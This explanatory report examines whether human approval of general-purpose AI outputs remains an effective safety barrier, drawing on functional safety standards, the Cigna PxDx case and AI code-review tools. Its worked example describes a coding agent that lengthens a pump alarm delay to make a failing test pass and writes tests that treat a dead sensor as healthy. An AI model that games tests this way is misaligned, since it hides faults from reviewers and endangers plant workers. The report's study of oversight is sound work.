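# Whether human confirmation can remain a safety barrier for the outputs of general-purpose AI

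## Human confirmation as a safety barrier, and what general-purpose AI changes

Human confirmation is a safety arrangement in which a person must approve an automated system's output before it takes effect. Safety engineers have often allowed machine learning into hazardous workplaces on this condition. For example, a model that monitors a pump's vibration may recommend a shutdown, but an operator presses the button. This design, in which the AI only recommends and a person's decision is the safeguard, is called an advisory pattern.

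General-purpose AI, meaning systems such as large language models that can produce many kinds of output for many tasks, has made human confirmation harder. These systems write program code, analyses and work plans, often faster than anyone can read them and sometimes with a skill that the approving person lacks. Whether approval still lowers risk under those conditions is disputed, and much of the dispute depends on numbers that functional safety engineers have long had to supply for other kinds of protection. The discussion therefore begins with their vocabulary.

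### Safety functions, barriers and failure on demand

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, the basic functional safety standard on which many industries build their own rules. IEC (2022) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and functional safety as the part of it that depends on a system or equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. For example, a pressure switch that cuts off a boiler's burner is a matter of functional safety because it protects people only if it works when the pressure climbs, whereas a thick wall between the boiler and the control room protects them without having to operate.

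Such a switch performs a safety function. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024) repeats the definition in IEC 61508, under which a safety function achieves or maintains a safe state of the equipment in respect of a specific hazardous event. The document is an unaltered national edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, the international technical report on functional safety and AI. The definition also covers "other risk reduction measures" besides electronics, and *Artificial Intelligence* concludes that non-technical functions count. A person can therefore, in principle, carry out a safety function.

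A person is still not a preferred choice. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), a basic guide to the standard, gives priority to removing or reducing hazards by design. Guards and protective devices, which include functional safety, come second, and information for end users comes last. Human confirmation of AI advice does not fit neatly into this order, because it serves as a protective device but consists of somebody responding well to information.

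A barrier is a measure that a risk analysis credits with stopping a hazardous event. Plants usually have several. The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on workplace safety, describes them as layers of protection that act as an accident progresses. If the operator ignores the warning about the pump, an automatic trip may still stop the motor. If the trip fails, a containment wall may hold the spill.

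Anyone who relies on a barrier to reduce risk has to state how often it would fail. Pepperl+Fuchs, a manufacturer of industrial sensors and safety equipment, defines the probability of failure on demand as the chance that a system is unavailable when a demand occurs, meaning when a dangerous situation requires it to act. One divided by this probability gives the risk reduction factor. A valve that fails once in 100 demands has a probability of failure on demand of 0.01 and a risk reduction factor of 100. A factor of 10 means that the barrier stops nine in ten dangerous events.

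The same arithmetic applies to a person. A demand occurs whenever a dangerous output reaches the approver. The catch rate is the share of dangerous or wrong outputs that the check stops, and the probability of failure on demand is one minus that rate. Someone who catches 90% provides a risk reduction factor of 10. At a catch rate of 30%, the factor is about 1.4, which is close to having no barrier. Engineers allow human barriers only modest credit in any case.

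Unlike a relief valve, which does nothing until the pressure rises, an approver handles every output. Dangerous outputs are not marked, so the approver has to recognise that a demand has occurred before responding to it. The frequency of demands also matters. IEC 61508 separates safety functions that face a demand at most once a year from those that face demands more often or control the equipment continuously. For the second group, engineers consider the rate of dangerous failures over time as well as the chance of failure in a single case. An approver who sees a few dangerous outputs each week far exceeds the once-a-year limit.

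### Where advice and AI-written code fall in TR 5469

When TR 5469 appeared, mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some prohibited it. The British standards body, BSI, lists the report as current and gives its publication date as 8 January 2024 (*Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems*, 2024). It is a technical report, so nothing in it is mandatory. According to Ladkin's *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024), this matters less outside the standards world, because courts take such documents as evidence of how the profession thinks things should be done.

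TR 5469 gives an example of a classification scheme with two axes. One axis, the usage level, describes what the AI does in relation to the safety system. The third column of the table below contains illustrations, of which the diagnostic function, the demand rate and the sandbox come from TR 5469 itself.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system; automated decisions possible | A vision model that stops a press when a hand enters it |
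| A2 | Part of the safety system; no automated decisions possible | A diagnostic function, or an adviser whose recommendation an operator must approve |
| B1 | A development tool only; automated decisions by the resulting function possible | A language model that drafts code for an automatic shutdown |
| B2 | A development tool only; no automated decisions possible | A language model that drafts code for a diagnostic display |
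| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A maintenance adviser that changes how often the safety system faces a demand |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | An AI system confined to a sandbox |

The other axis, the technology class, describes how well engineers can show that the AI is safe. Class I covers AI that they can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. Class II covers AI for which those standards fall short, but engineers can identify extra requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. Class III covers AI for which they cannot identify such requirements and methods. One product may contain components from different classes. For example, the C++ libraries underneath a neural network can be Class I, while the deep learning model on top is more likely Class II or III.

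None of the six levels is called "advisory"; "advisory pattern" is this report's own term. An AI adviser built into the safety system, with a person making the decision, fits A2 best. An adviser outside the system that only influences what operators do fits C. For AI that writes safety code, the level depends on what the finished code will do. On a plain reading of the definition, a language model that drafts the logic of an automatic shutdown belongs at B1, even if engineers approve every line.

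For Class III technology, the scheme's entry is the same from A1 to C: no known set of properties and methods reduces risk sufficiently. The scheme's text does not mention large language models in this connection, but it describes neural networks whose parameters are too complex for anyone to understand, analyse and verify, and a large language model fits that description. Putting a person in charge of the decision moves such a model from A1 to A2 but leaves the entry unchanged, which is a difficulty for defenders of the advisory pattern. Existing standards apply to all three classes only at level D, where the AI has no effect on the safety function. An AI whose advice people listen to does have an effect, so it does not qualify for level D.

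A defender would probably do best to argue for level C, which includes AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk. If the plant would be safe enough with the operator and the automatic trip alone, the adviser's contribution is extra. This argument assumes that bad advice leaves the operator no worse off than no advice would, a factual claim about people that the scheme cannot settle.

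Code raises a different difficulty because an engineer approves shutdown code once and it then acts for years without further confirmation, whereas an operator who approves pump shutdowns judges each event as it comes. An error the engineer misses leads to a systematic failure, which IEC 61508 defines as one tied deterministically to a cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or similar factors. The failure recurs whenever the triggering condition does.

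### The warning in clause 8.2

Clause 8.2 of TR 5469, on automation and control, discusses adding a "supervisor" that validates or approves an AI system's decisions. The first choice is a technical control function, but TR 5469 says this is not feasible in some situations, such as when decisions are highly complex or the system has learned new behaviour. Another option is a person who steps in when a situation becomes critical, or whose job is to "acknowledge system decisions". To help that person, TR 5469 suggests a further system at level C or D, such as a simulator that shows the consequences of each possible decision.

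However, the drafters write that even with humans in the loop, "sometimes this does not reduce such risks to a suitable level", and that human oversight can introduce additional risks. In their example, an autonomous system is driving with great caution because there is black ice on the road. The driver, who does not know about the ice and cannot see the reason for the caution, takes over from a system that was behaving correctly and makes things worse.

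The word "sometimes" specifies neither frequency nor conditions, so the clause does not support a claim that confirmation works or that it fails. It does show that a committee of functional safety and AI specialists did not regard a human in the loop as sufficient on its own. The clause also does not distinguish between two roles that differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If a driver monitoring a car fails to intervene, the car keeps going, whereas an output that an approver fails to approve has no effect, which is often the safer outcome.

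Ladkin, writing about the same technical report, notes that researchers have studied the weaknesses of supervisory control for decades, and he describes Tesla's Autopilot, which drivers are supposed to monitor actively. In at least two fatal crashes, the car did not recognise an obstacle, a crossing truck in one case and a metal guardrail in the other, and the driver did not react. These crashes are more direct evidence about monitoring than about confirmation, because an approver has to act before the machine can, though clicking "approve" may take very little attention. Ladkin excludes large language models from his analysis, so it applies to them only by analogy.

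Explanations offer the approver limited help. TR 5469 notes in clause 8.3 that a system may give clear and coherent information about its decision-making that is nevertheless inaccurate or incomplete, and that a high degree of transparency can overload the person with information.

### A successor still in draft

ISO and the IEC are preparing a three-part replacement, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It will be a technical specification, which can contain requirements, unlike a technical report. According to BSI, a joint working group is writing it, with members from the two organisations' AI committee and the IEC committee for functional safety. DIN, the German standards body, lists Part 1 with the subtitle "Requirements" and Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 will contain examples of application.

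TR 5469 covers the use of AI to design and develop safety-related functions. In the new text, Part 1 covers AI that helps to "design, develop and verify" them. The addition of "verify" extends the scope to checking safety functions, which bears on AI-written code.

As of early October 2026, the ISO/IEC specification is still a draft. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024, and voting and comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. Reynolds & Moore, whose engineer Jordan Punch votes in the working group, put the "future direction" of Part 1 on the agenda of a webinar in June 2026. The firm's two-day course on 14 and 15 October 2026 still relies on a draft text. Engineers who want to use AI in a safety function today therefore have the 2024 report, with its unfilled Class III column, and no binding international replacement.

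### From one alarm to any task

The pump adviser is an example of the advisory pattern under good conditions. The model watches one machine and raises one alarm, and the plant has an agreed response to it. An operator who doubts the alarm can read a gauge. If the alarm is false, the plant goes without the pump for an hour. Now suppose the same plant asks a language model to rewrite the pump's control program, draft the site's maintenance plan and analyse last month's near misses, and the operator's supervisor has to approve whatever it produces.

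First, general-purpose AI can give a supervisor more to confirm in the same working hours. An alarm tied to one threshold may sound a few times a month, while a language model produces output whenever anyone asks. An AI agent, a system that takes a series of steps towards a goal on its own, can request approval at every step.

Variety undermines the safety function more directly, because a safety function needs a specific hazardous event and a safe state. For the pump alarm, the event is a seized bearing and the safe state is a stopped pump. A request to "improve the control program" does not specify the hazardous events, and rejecting the output is not reliably safe, because rejecting a sound repair leaves the old fault in place. Variety also makes it hard to measure how reliable the approver is. A plant can test operators on one alarm and get a meaningful catch rate, but someone who approves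 both code and chemical inventories has a separate catch rate for each, which may be excellent for one and close to zero for the other.

An operator often knows things about the pump that the vibration model has no data on, such as that a contractor was hammering nearby. With general-purpose AI, the approver may be the less informed one, and the plant may employ nobody in the relevant field. A mechanical engineer who approves an electrical calculation can check that it looks orderly, but this is a much weaker test than checking that it is right, even when the calculation comes with a fluent explanation. A less informed approver may also reject correct output, as in the black ice case.

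The remaining question is whether anyone can know the right answer at the time of approval. TR 5469 uses the software term "test oracle" for a source of information that determines whether a test has passed or failed. For the pump alarm, the oracle is the gauge, which gives a reading within minutes. For shutdown code that handles a rare combination of faults, the decisive evidence may not be available until those faults occur, years after approval. For a maintenance plan, there may be no single right answer. TR 5469 observes that AI development may start from vague specifications or goals, and that this vagueness is likely to undermine even the definition of a tolerable level of safety. A two-sentence request to a language model is an extremely vague specification.

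These differences depend on how people use the technology, not on what the model is called. If a plant restricted a large language model to the single pump alarm, volume, variety and the availability of a gauge would be as favourable as for the narrow adviser, although the model would probably stay in Class III. An organisation can also change some of the four points more than others. A manager can refuse to accept more outputs than the staff can review, or hire an electrical engineer, but extra staff would not make a rare fault test the shutdown code any sooner.

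### Errors let through

Much of the disagreement about human confirmation comes down to three quantities:

*errors let through = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)*

The error rate is the share of outputs that are seriously wrong. Multiplying outputs by the error rate gives the number of demands on the human barrier, and the term in brackets is the barrier's probability of failure on demand.

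Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team receives 200 AI outputs a week, 2% of them are seriously wrong, and the team catches 90% of the wrong ones. Four bad outputs arrive each week, and on average 0.4 get through. If the team then expands its use of AI to 2,000 outputs a week with the same error rate, and its catch rate falls to 30% because nobody has time to read properly, 40 bad outputs arrive each week and 28 get through.

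Seventy times as many errors now get through, with a factor of 10 coming from volume and a factor of 7 from the decline in checking. To get back to 0.4 a week at the higher volume, reviewers would have to catch 99% of the errors, which is a risk reduction factor of 100. Better AI would reduce the errors that get through only in proportion to its lower error rate. If that rate fell tenfold to 0.2%, only four bad outputs a week would reach reviewers, as at the start, but at a 30% catch rate 2.8 of them would still get through. The catch rate may also change as the other quantities do. A reviewer who spends 40 hours a week on approvals has 12 minutes for each output at 200 a week, but only 72 seconds at 2,000.

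The formula treats all serious errors as equally serious and equally visible, but a team with a 90% catch rate may find every obvious mistake and miss every subtle one. The catch rate is also hard to measure, because reviewers don't know which errors they missed. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) lists "confirmation-gating" among the measures of AI agents that could provide quantitative evidence for functional safety analysis, and cites TR 5469 in this context. Going by the plain meaning of the term, this would measure whether an agent stops to ask, not the catch rate of the person who answers.

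The calculation also leaves out harm that the approver adds, the risk in the black ice example. Suppose reviewers wrongly reject or "correct" one sound output in 100, and each such mistake is as serious as an error let through. In the team with 200 outputs, this adds about 2 errors a week to the 0.4 that reviewers miss, for a total of 2.4. The check is still worthwhile because 4 errors would have gone through without it. In the team with 2,000 outputs, it adds 19.6 to the 28 missed, for a total of 47.6 a week, compared with 40 if nobody had checked anything.

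## The case that human approval becomes a formality

The fall in the catch rate from 90% to 30% in the example above was invented. Critics of human confirmation argue that some fall of this kind is to be expected, even if nobody is lazy. Several writers have made parts of the case, which amounts to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Reviewing an output takes a person time, and that time does not shrink when the system produces more outputs.
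2. Most outputs are harmless, so approving is usually right and becomes a habit.
3. The reviewer often knows less than a sound judgement of the output would require.
4. Refusing an output costs the reviewer more than approving it.

Therefore, the person stays in the procedure but stops few errors.

The critics also object to the nominal human, a person who formally approves outputs but has no real chance of noticing or stopping an error. They say this arrangement does harm because the person takes the blame for failures and organisations get an excuse to deploy systems they should not have used.

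### Time, habit, knowledge and incentives

Programmers complain most about not having enough time to review code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analyses blog posts and Reddit threads in which practitioners discuss how AI is changing code review. A common complaint is that coding agents write code faster than people can review it, so review holds up everything else. The researchers treat these texts as arguments rather than measurements, and warn that early adopters and vendors are overrepresented. Unreviewed changes are not dangerous while they wait, but the bottleneck becomes a safety problem when somebody shortens the queue by reading less.

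In 2026, the security newsletter Resilient Cyber applied the point about habit to AI agents. Its example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user for permission before it changes files or runs commands. Anthropic says users approve 93% of these requests. It also describes approval fatigue, in which people scrutinize requests less as they handle many, mostly harmless, ones. The newsletter concludes that approval has become "a formality that users power through to maintain their workflow".

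The 93% figure alone isn't enough to support that conclusion. If 93 of every 100 requests were harmless and users refused the other seven, a perfect reviewer would produce the same figure. The newsletter's other numbers from Anthropic are better evidence of habit. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. But experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to stop approving each step and watch the agent's work instead, which supports the critics about approval but not about human supervision in general.

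The most developed argument about knowledge concerns government use of algorithms. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. He defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm gives a particular prediction or decision, which is close to human confirmation. He argues that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes. In his view, judging whether a prediction is good is harder than making one.

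Green describes London police officers who used live facial recognition and judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. In research he cites, it persisted after people were trained and told to verify the suggestions. Explanations did not reliably help either, because people sometimes trusted a wrong recommendation more when it was explained. He also notes that people's skills can deteriorate when a system takes over part of their task.

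Some of his evidence concerns people who override algorithms. US judges often reject algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, usually to detain them. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. People can therefore disagree with a system often and still miss its errors, so a high refusal rate is no better a measure of the catch rate than a high approval rate.

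Some invented numbers illustrate the incentive problem. Suppose that careful reading of an output takes 12 minutes, that 2% of outputs are seriously wrong, and that careful reading catches 90% of these. The organisation loses 100 hours to each error that gets through. The reviewer loses five hours, and only in one case out of four, because many errors come to light late or are never traced to the reviewer.

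*organisation's expected saving per output = 0.02 × 0.9 × 6,000 minutes = 108 minutes*

*reviewer's expected saving per output = 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.25 × 300 minutes = 1.35 minutes*

Careful reading saves the organisation far more time than it takes, but the reviewer spends 12 minutes to save just over one. Refusing approval is a further burden, because the reviewer has to give a reason and hold up a colleague, and may be proved wrong the same afternoon. If better AI reduces the error rate to 0.2%, the organisation loses time too, because careful reading then saves it only 10.8 minutes. The calculation leaves out professional pride, legal duties and harm to third parties, which are probably the main reasons many reviewers read more carefully than it predicts.

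### Claim denials at Cigna

A well-documented case of very fast sign-off predates general-purpose AI. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at the US health insurer Cigna. The software compares the treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and flags the claim if that combination is not accepted on Cigna's list. A medical director, who is a doctor employed by Cigna, then signs the denial. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

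According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor described signing 50 denials in ten seconds. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months. Spending one minute on each would have taken about 2,000 hours, roughly six times what a full-time employee works in that period.

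The incentives clearly favored quick sign-off. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills without question. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the team behind PxDx, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and that manual review would have meant hiring many more medical directors. The directors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared their cases. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so few mistakes would come back to the doctor who had signed.

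At least one wrong denial got past Cigna's doctors. The company refused to pay for a patient's $350 vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no earlier record of the deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid. ProPublica's report does not say how many of the 300,000 denials it describes were wrong, so readers cannot calculate from it how often the doctors caught errors.

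Cigna disputes the account. Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple process that uses software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", to match codes, and said that no patient goes without care because the review happens after treatment. In a longer statement, Cigna says that the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically pays 94% of the claims in this process, and that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with an updated code. It also says that medical directors do review the claims whose codes do not match and have no incentive to deny them, but the statement gives no figure for the time they spend. In its answer to a lawsuit by patients, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

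In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a judge in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found that the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx. He let other plaintiffs sue for unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, Courthouse News reported, because Cigna's own requirements call for a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. A court generally assumes at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish how the doctors worked. Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked for a class of 3 million members in October 2026.

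If the reporting is right, the Cigna case strongly supports the premises about time and incentives. It gives little support to the premise about habit, because the doctors did not start out careful and slowly become careless. On Muney's account, the company designed the process so that they would not review anything. The doctors had medical expertise that the code-matching software lacked, but they did not open the files. The case therefore shows that a required signature can become a formality when nobody checks what it catches. It does not show whether the same would happen to a reviewer who is trying to find errors.

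### Excusing the deployment and taking the blame

Green thinks rules requiring human oversight can be worse than useless. Twenty of the 41 policies restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. The best known is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Read literally, such a rule no longer applies once any person takes part, which gives organisations a reason to add someone who merely approves the machine's decisions. Under UK and EU guidance, a person's involvement must be "meaningful" to take a decision outside the rule, but Green found no policy that defined the word precisely.

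Green's main example is a 2016 decision of the Wisconsin Supreme Court, *State v. Loomis*. The court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because it found that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and has to be good enough to change sentences if it sometimes does. The court relied on the judge's discretion and so avoided deciding whether COMPAS was good enough.

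At the catch rates in the earlier example, a company that expects its reviewers to catch 90% of errors when they catch only 30% lets through seven times as many errors as it meant to allow. If it had not trusted the reviewers, it might have used the system less or not at all. Green documents officials who defend a tool by citing human discretion, though this does not prove that they would otherwise have rejected it.

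In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by placing blame on the nearest human operator, who had limited control over what happened.

One of Elish's cases is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's autonomous mode had switched off the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was likely not at fault and that he might seek charges against the safety driver, who had been glancing down just before the crash. The driver's job was to monitor the car, and most of Elish's detailed accident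 cases involve monitoring of this kind. She comes closer to confirmation with a 2015 Tesla proposal for cars that would change lanes by themselves only after the driver approved the move with the turn signal. Using the signal would have put the driver's consent to each lane change on record.

Green describes a similar pattern in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed its users, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

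Elish does not claim that operators always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine to give patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, the accidents became public only after months of investigation, and the press blamed the computer. Her evidence consists of a few famous accidents and their news coverage, so it shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is. At Cigna, the patients sued the company, not the doctors who signed, and the company's promise of a doctor's review helped their case survive. Nominal human review can expose an organisation to legal risk as well as shield it, at least when the organisation has promised that review in writing.

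### What the four premises can support

All four premises are at least partly empirical. A reviewer's hours are limited, but the time a sound check takes depends on the tools, and a reviewer may not have to read everything. The claim about habit is a prediction about behaviour over time, and the data on code do not all support it. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the share of merged AI-written changes that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, matching the rate for human-written changes. Incentives vary by employer, and a company that rewards justified refusals and traces errors back to approvals makes refusal more rewarding and careless approval riskier for the reviewer.

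The premise about knowledge is strong for the cases that Green studied and uncertain elsewhere. Nobody can look up whether a defendant will be arrested again next year, so a judge has nothing to check the score against. But a programmer can run a program, and an engineer can substitute a proposed solution into the equations, so checking these outputs may be much easier than producing them. Someone reviewing a maintenance plan or an accident analysis is closer to the judge's position.

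Even if every premise is true, it does not follow that reviewers would catch few errors. The premises are reasons to expect the catch rate to fall, but they do not establish how far. A drop from 90% to 60% would be serious, since four times as many errors would get through, but reviewers would still catch most errors. They might also keep noticing the blatant ones, which are the most dangerous in some workplaces.

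The argument's four premises also apply to a senior engineer who signs a junior colleague's drawings. The engineer has limited hours, sees mostly sound work, may know less about some details and finds it socially awkward to send a drawing back. Yet few people would call this review a formality. If the premises show that approving AI output is worthless, they show the same about most professional supervision. Green's own sources include an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

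Critics reasonably answer that a senior engineer's signature is a second barrier, because the junior engineer has already checked the drawing, will be embarrassed by a mistake and learns from a correction. With AI output, the approver may be the first person to look at it. A tired or confused person's work also tends to show it, while a language model can write a wrong analysis as fluently as a right one. The volume of AI output can also be much larger, since no junior engineer produces 2,000 drawings a week. The strength of the case against confirmation therefore depends on how much output arrives, how visible its errors are and who has checked it before.

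Green does not recommend removing the person. He proposes that, before using an algorithm, a government agency justify in writing why it needs one, present evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public review and approval. An agency without such evidence could not cite human oversight as a safeguard.

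## The case that better tools can keep human review effective

The critics' premises about time, habit and knowledge apply to a reviewer who receives a finished output and has to make sense of it alone. Optimists reply that this is a poor way to present outputs for review and that designers can change it.

Gubitosa (2026), in *The real bottleneck in code review isn't reviewing code*, makes this argument about pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project submitted for review before they are merged. The reviewer sees a list of changed lines and has to work out what the author wanted before judging whether the change achieves it. AI agents have multiplied the changes while the review interface has stayed the same, so people skim. Gubitosa argues that software could work out what the author wanted and leave people to decide whether the change is right and what it might break.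 The article appeared on the blog of CodeRabbit, which sells such a tool. Cognition's *Devin Review* (2026), which announces a competing product, gives much the same diagnosis. Cognition objects that the code-hosting site GitHub shows changed files in alphabetical order, and that long pull requests invite a "Lazy LGTM", a quick "looks good to me".

Some supporters of the idea do not sell review tools. Engineers at Meta built one for the company's own use and evaluated it themselves in *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026). Agarwal and colleagues turned practitioners' claims into testable propositions, including the claim that AI assistance helps the same reviewer find more defects in the same time. Academic researchers such as Haupt and Brynjolfsson argue more generally that AI should augment human abilities, and experiments with AI critics and debaters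 apply a related idea to answers that a judge could not have produced.

### A change of 2,000 lines

Suppose the plant from the earlier examples buys a new model of vibration sensor, and an engineer asks a coding agent to make the pump-monitoring program work with it. The agent returns a change of 2,000 lines. About 900 lines are tests, 600 are existing code that the agent has moved to other files, 300 are log messages and formatting, and 200 contain new behaviour. The change has three mistakes:

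- The program crashes when the sensor sends an empty message.
- The alarm on every pump now waits 60 seconds instead of 5, because the agent lengthened the delay to get a failing test to pass.
- When the new sensor stops sending, the screen keeps showing its last reading, so a dead sensor looks like a healthy pump. The agent's own tests treat this as correct.

If a careful reader covers 400 lines an hour, the whole change takes five hours. A reviewer who has one hour can read a fifth of it properly or skim all of it, starting with whichever file comes first alphabetically. She has to notice one altered number in a settings file to catch the second mistake, and some missing code to catch the third. All the tests pass, so she will probably approve the change.

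### Clearing routine defects first

An AI reviewer can read all 2,000 lines before the person opens the change. Cognition's tool marks probable bugs in red, warnings in yellow and general comments in grey. The coding agent can then correct the problems. Cognition added this step after users wasted time copying comments from one system to the other (*Closing the Agent Loop*, 2026). In the example, the AI reviewer reports the crash and the agent repairs it without the person having to think about it. She still has to decide whether the remaining comments are right and look for mistakes that no comment mentions.

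Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of AI agents that examines pull requests but does not approve them, because "that's still a human call". Anthropic says that 54% of its own pull requests now receive substantive review comments, up from 16%, but these percentages don't measure how many errors were stopped. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic also says its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That suggests few false alarms but doesn't show how much the agents missed. Some developers doubted that a 20-minute wait and a price of $15 to $25 per pull request would suit teams with many changes.

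An AI reviewer may also concentrate on the wrong things. At Meta, security accounted for 19.1% of the human comments Maddila and colleagues sampled but only 2.0% of the AI comments, while almost a third of the AI comments concerned best practices and standards. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI because the human sample included only comments that led to a code change. Still, a person who assumes the AI reviewer has covered security would be relying on it for something it seldom commented on.

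### Ranking by risk

Reviewers can also spend their time on the outputs most likely to cause harm. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a machine-learning model that predicts how likely each code change is to cause a production incident, meaning a failure in a live service. Each part of the company sets its own risk threshold. Changes below it can go live after automatic checks, and riskier ones go to human reviewers. Their example of the aim is to flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents.

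The earlier team receives 2,000 outputs a week and lets 28 of the 40 serious errors through. With a ranking this good, its reviewers would read only the riskiest 200 outputs, which contain 24 of the errors. They would again have 12 minutes for each, and could return to a catch rate of 90% on the outputs they read.

*errors let through = 24 × 0.1 + 16 = 18.4 a week*

Ranking therefore removes about a third of the errors that got through. Of the 18.4 that remain, 16 are in outputs nobody reads, so making the reviewers more careful would hardly help. A better ranking or good automatic checks on the unread outputs would help more. Adams and colleagues report that the changes their system handled caused incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes. That rate is roughly what one would hope for if the score picks out harmless changes, but it doesn't show how well people review the dangerous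 ones.

A tool can also rank the parts of a single change. In the Meta system, one pass of a language model proposes regions of code that deserve attention, and a second pass discards the weak proposals. The reviewer sees the top few, with reasons. For the pump program, the tool might put the settings file first, and the reviewer would ask why the alarm delay had changed. She would still have to judge whether 60 seconds is safe and whether to trust the tool about the regions it left out. On 208 changes with known problems, Maddila and colleagues found that the highlighted regions covered only about 10% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, compared with about 3% for the previous AI reviewer.

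Ranking also applies to AI agents that ask permission to act. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people whether an assistant should share particular data in imagined situations. They then trained a system to predict each person's answers, and it was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time when it was confident. An agent could use such a system to settle the predictable requests and interrupt its user only for the rest. However, the system learns to predict people's answers even when those answers are unsafe. The participants often gave too much or too little permission, and a system trained on the answers of someone who approves requests out of fatigue would learn to approve them too.

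### Evidence and separate claims

An output can come with the material a reviewer needs to check it. The agent would list its claims about the pump program, such as "the program accepts readings from the new sensor" and "no alarm setting has changed", with a test result or a few lines of code beside each. A false claim is easier to find than a wrong line of code because the reviewer knows what to compare the claim with. An accident analysis could likewise link each statement to an entry in the plant's log. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, argues that projects should make evidence, risk, ownership and the use of AI visible before a contribution takes up anyone's attention.

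If the agent writes the list, however, it may leave out the alarm delay. The Meta system addresses this by comparing two separate descriptions. One model reads the developer's conversation with the coding agent and related documents, but not the code, and infers what the developer wanted. Another model reads only the code and lists what it does. The system then scores the gap between the request and the result, which the engineers call drift, from 0 to 100. An alarm delay that appears in the code but nowhere in the conversation would count as an unrequested change.

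Maddila and colleagues tested the score on 118 changes that people had already rated. The system put 84% of the changes with major drift in the right category, but only 35% of those with moderate drift, usually missing by one category. A change that does what the engineer asked except for one harmful line might well fall in the middle of the scale, where the system is least accurate.

The reviewer also has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim. The agent's tests for a silent sensor pass because they check that the last reading stays on the screen. A reviewer who sees "sensor failure: 12 tests passed" has to open a test and ask whether an operator would want that behaviour. Links to sources have a similar limit, since they show where a statement came from but not which log entries the analysis ignored.

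### Reviewing the plan

The silent sensor is easier to deal with before any code exists. Suppose the agent first has to submit a one-page plan with the sentence "If no new reading arrives, the display keeps the most recent value." An engineer who has seen sensors fail is far more likely to object to that sentence than to notice the same decision among 2,000 lines of code. Objecting is also easier at this stage because there is no code to throw away. This weakens the critics' fourth premise, that refusing is harder for the reviewer than approving.

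For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed an engineering manager at Microsoft who asks his team to write a document explaining the design and the reasons for it, and to keep it with the code. Newman and colleagues recommend that review tools display the author's intent or design prominently, while keeping the code easy to access.

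A plan shows only the decisions its author thought to mention. If it leaves out sensor failure, the reviewer has to notice the omission, which takes the same knowledge she would have needed to find the gap in the code. She also still has to check that the finished program follows the plan. The longer alarm delay, for instance, would not have been in any plan, because the agent introduced it while trying to get a test to pass.

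### Smaller parts

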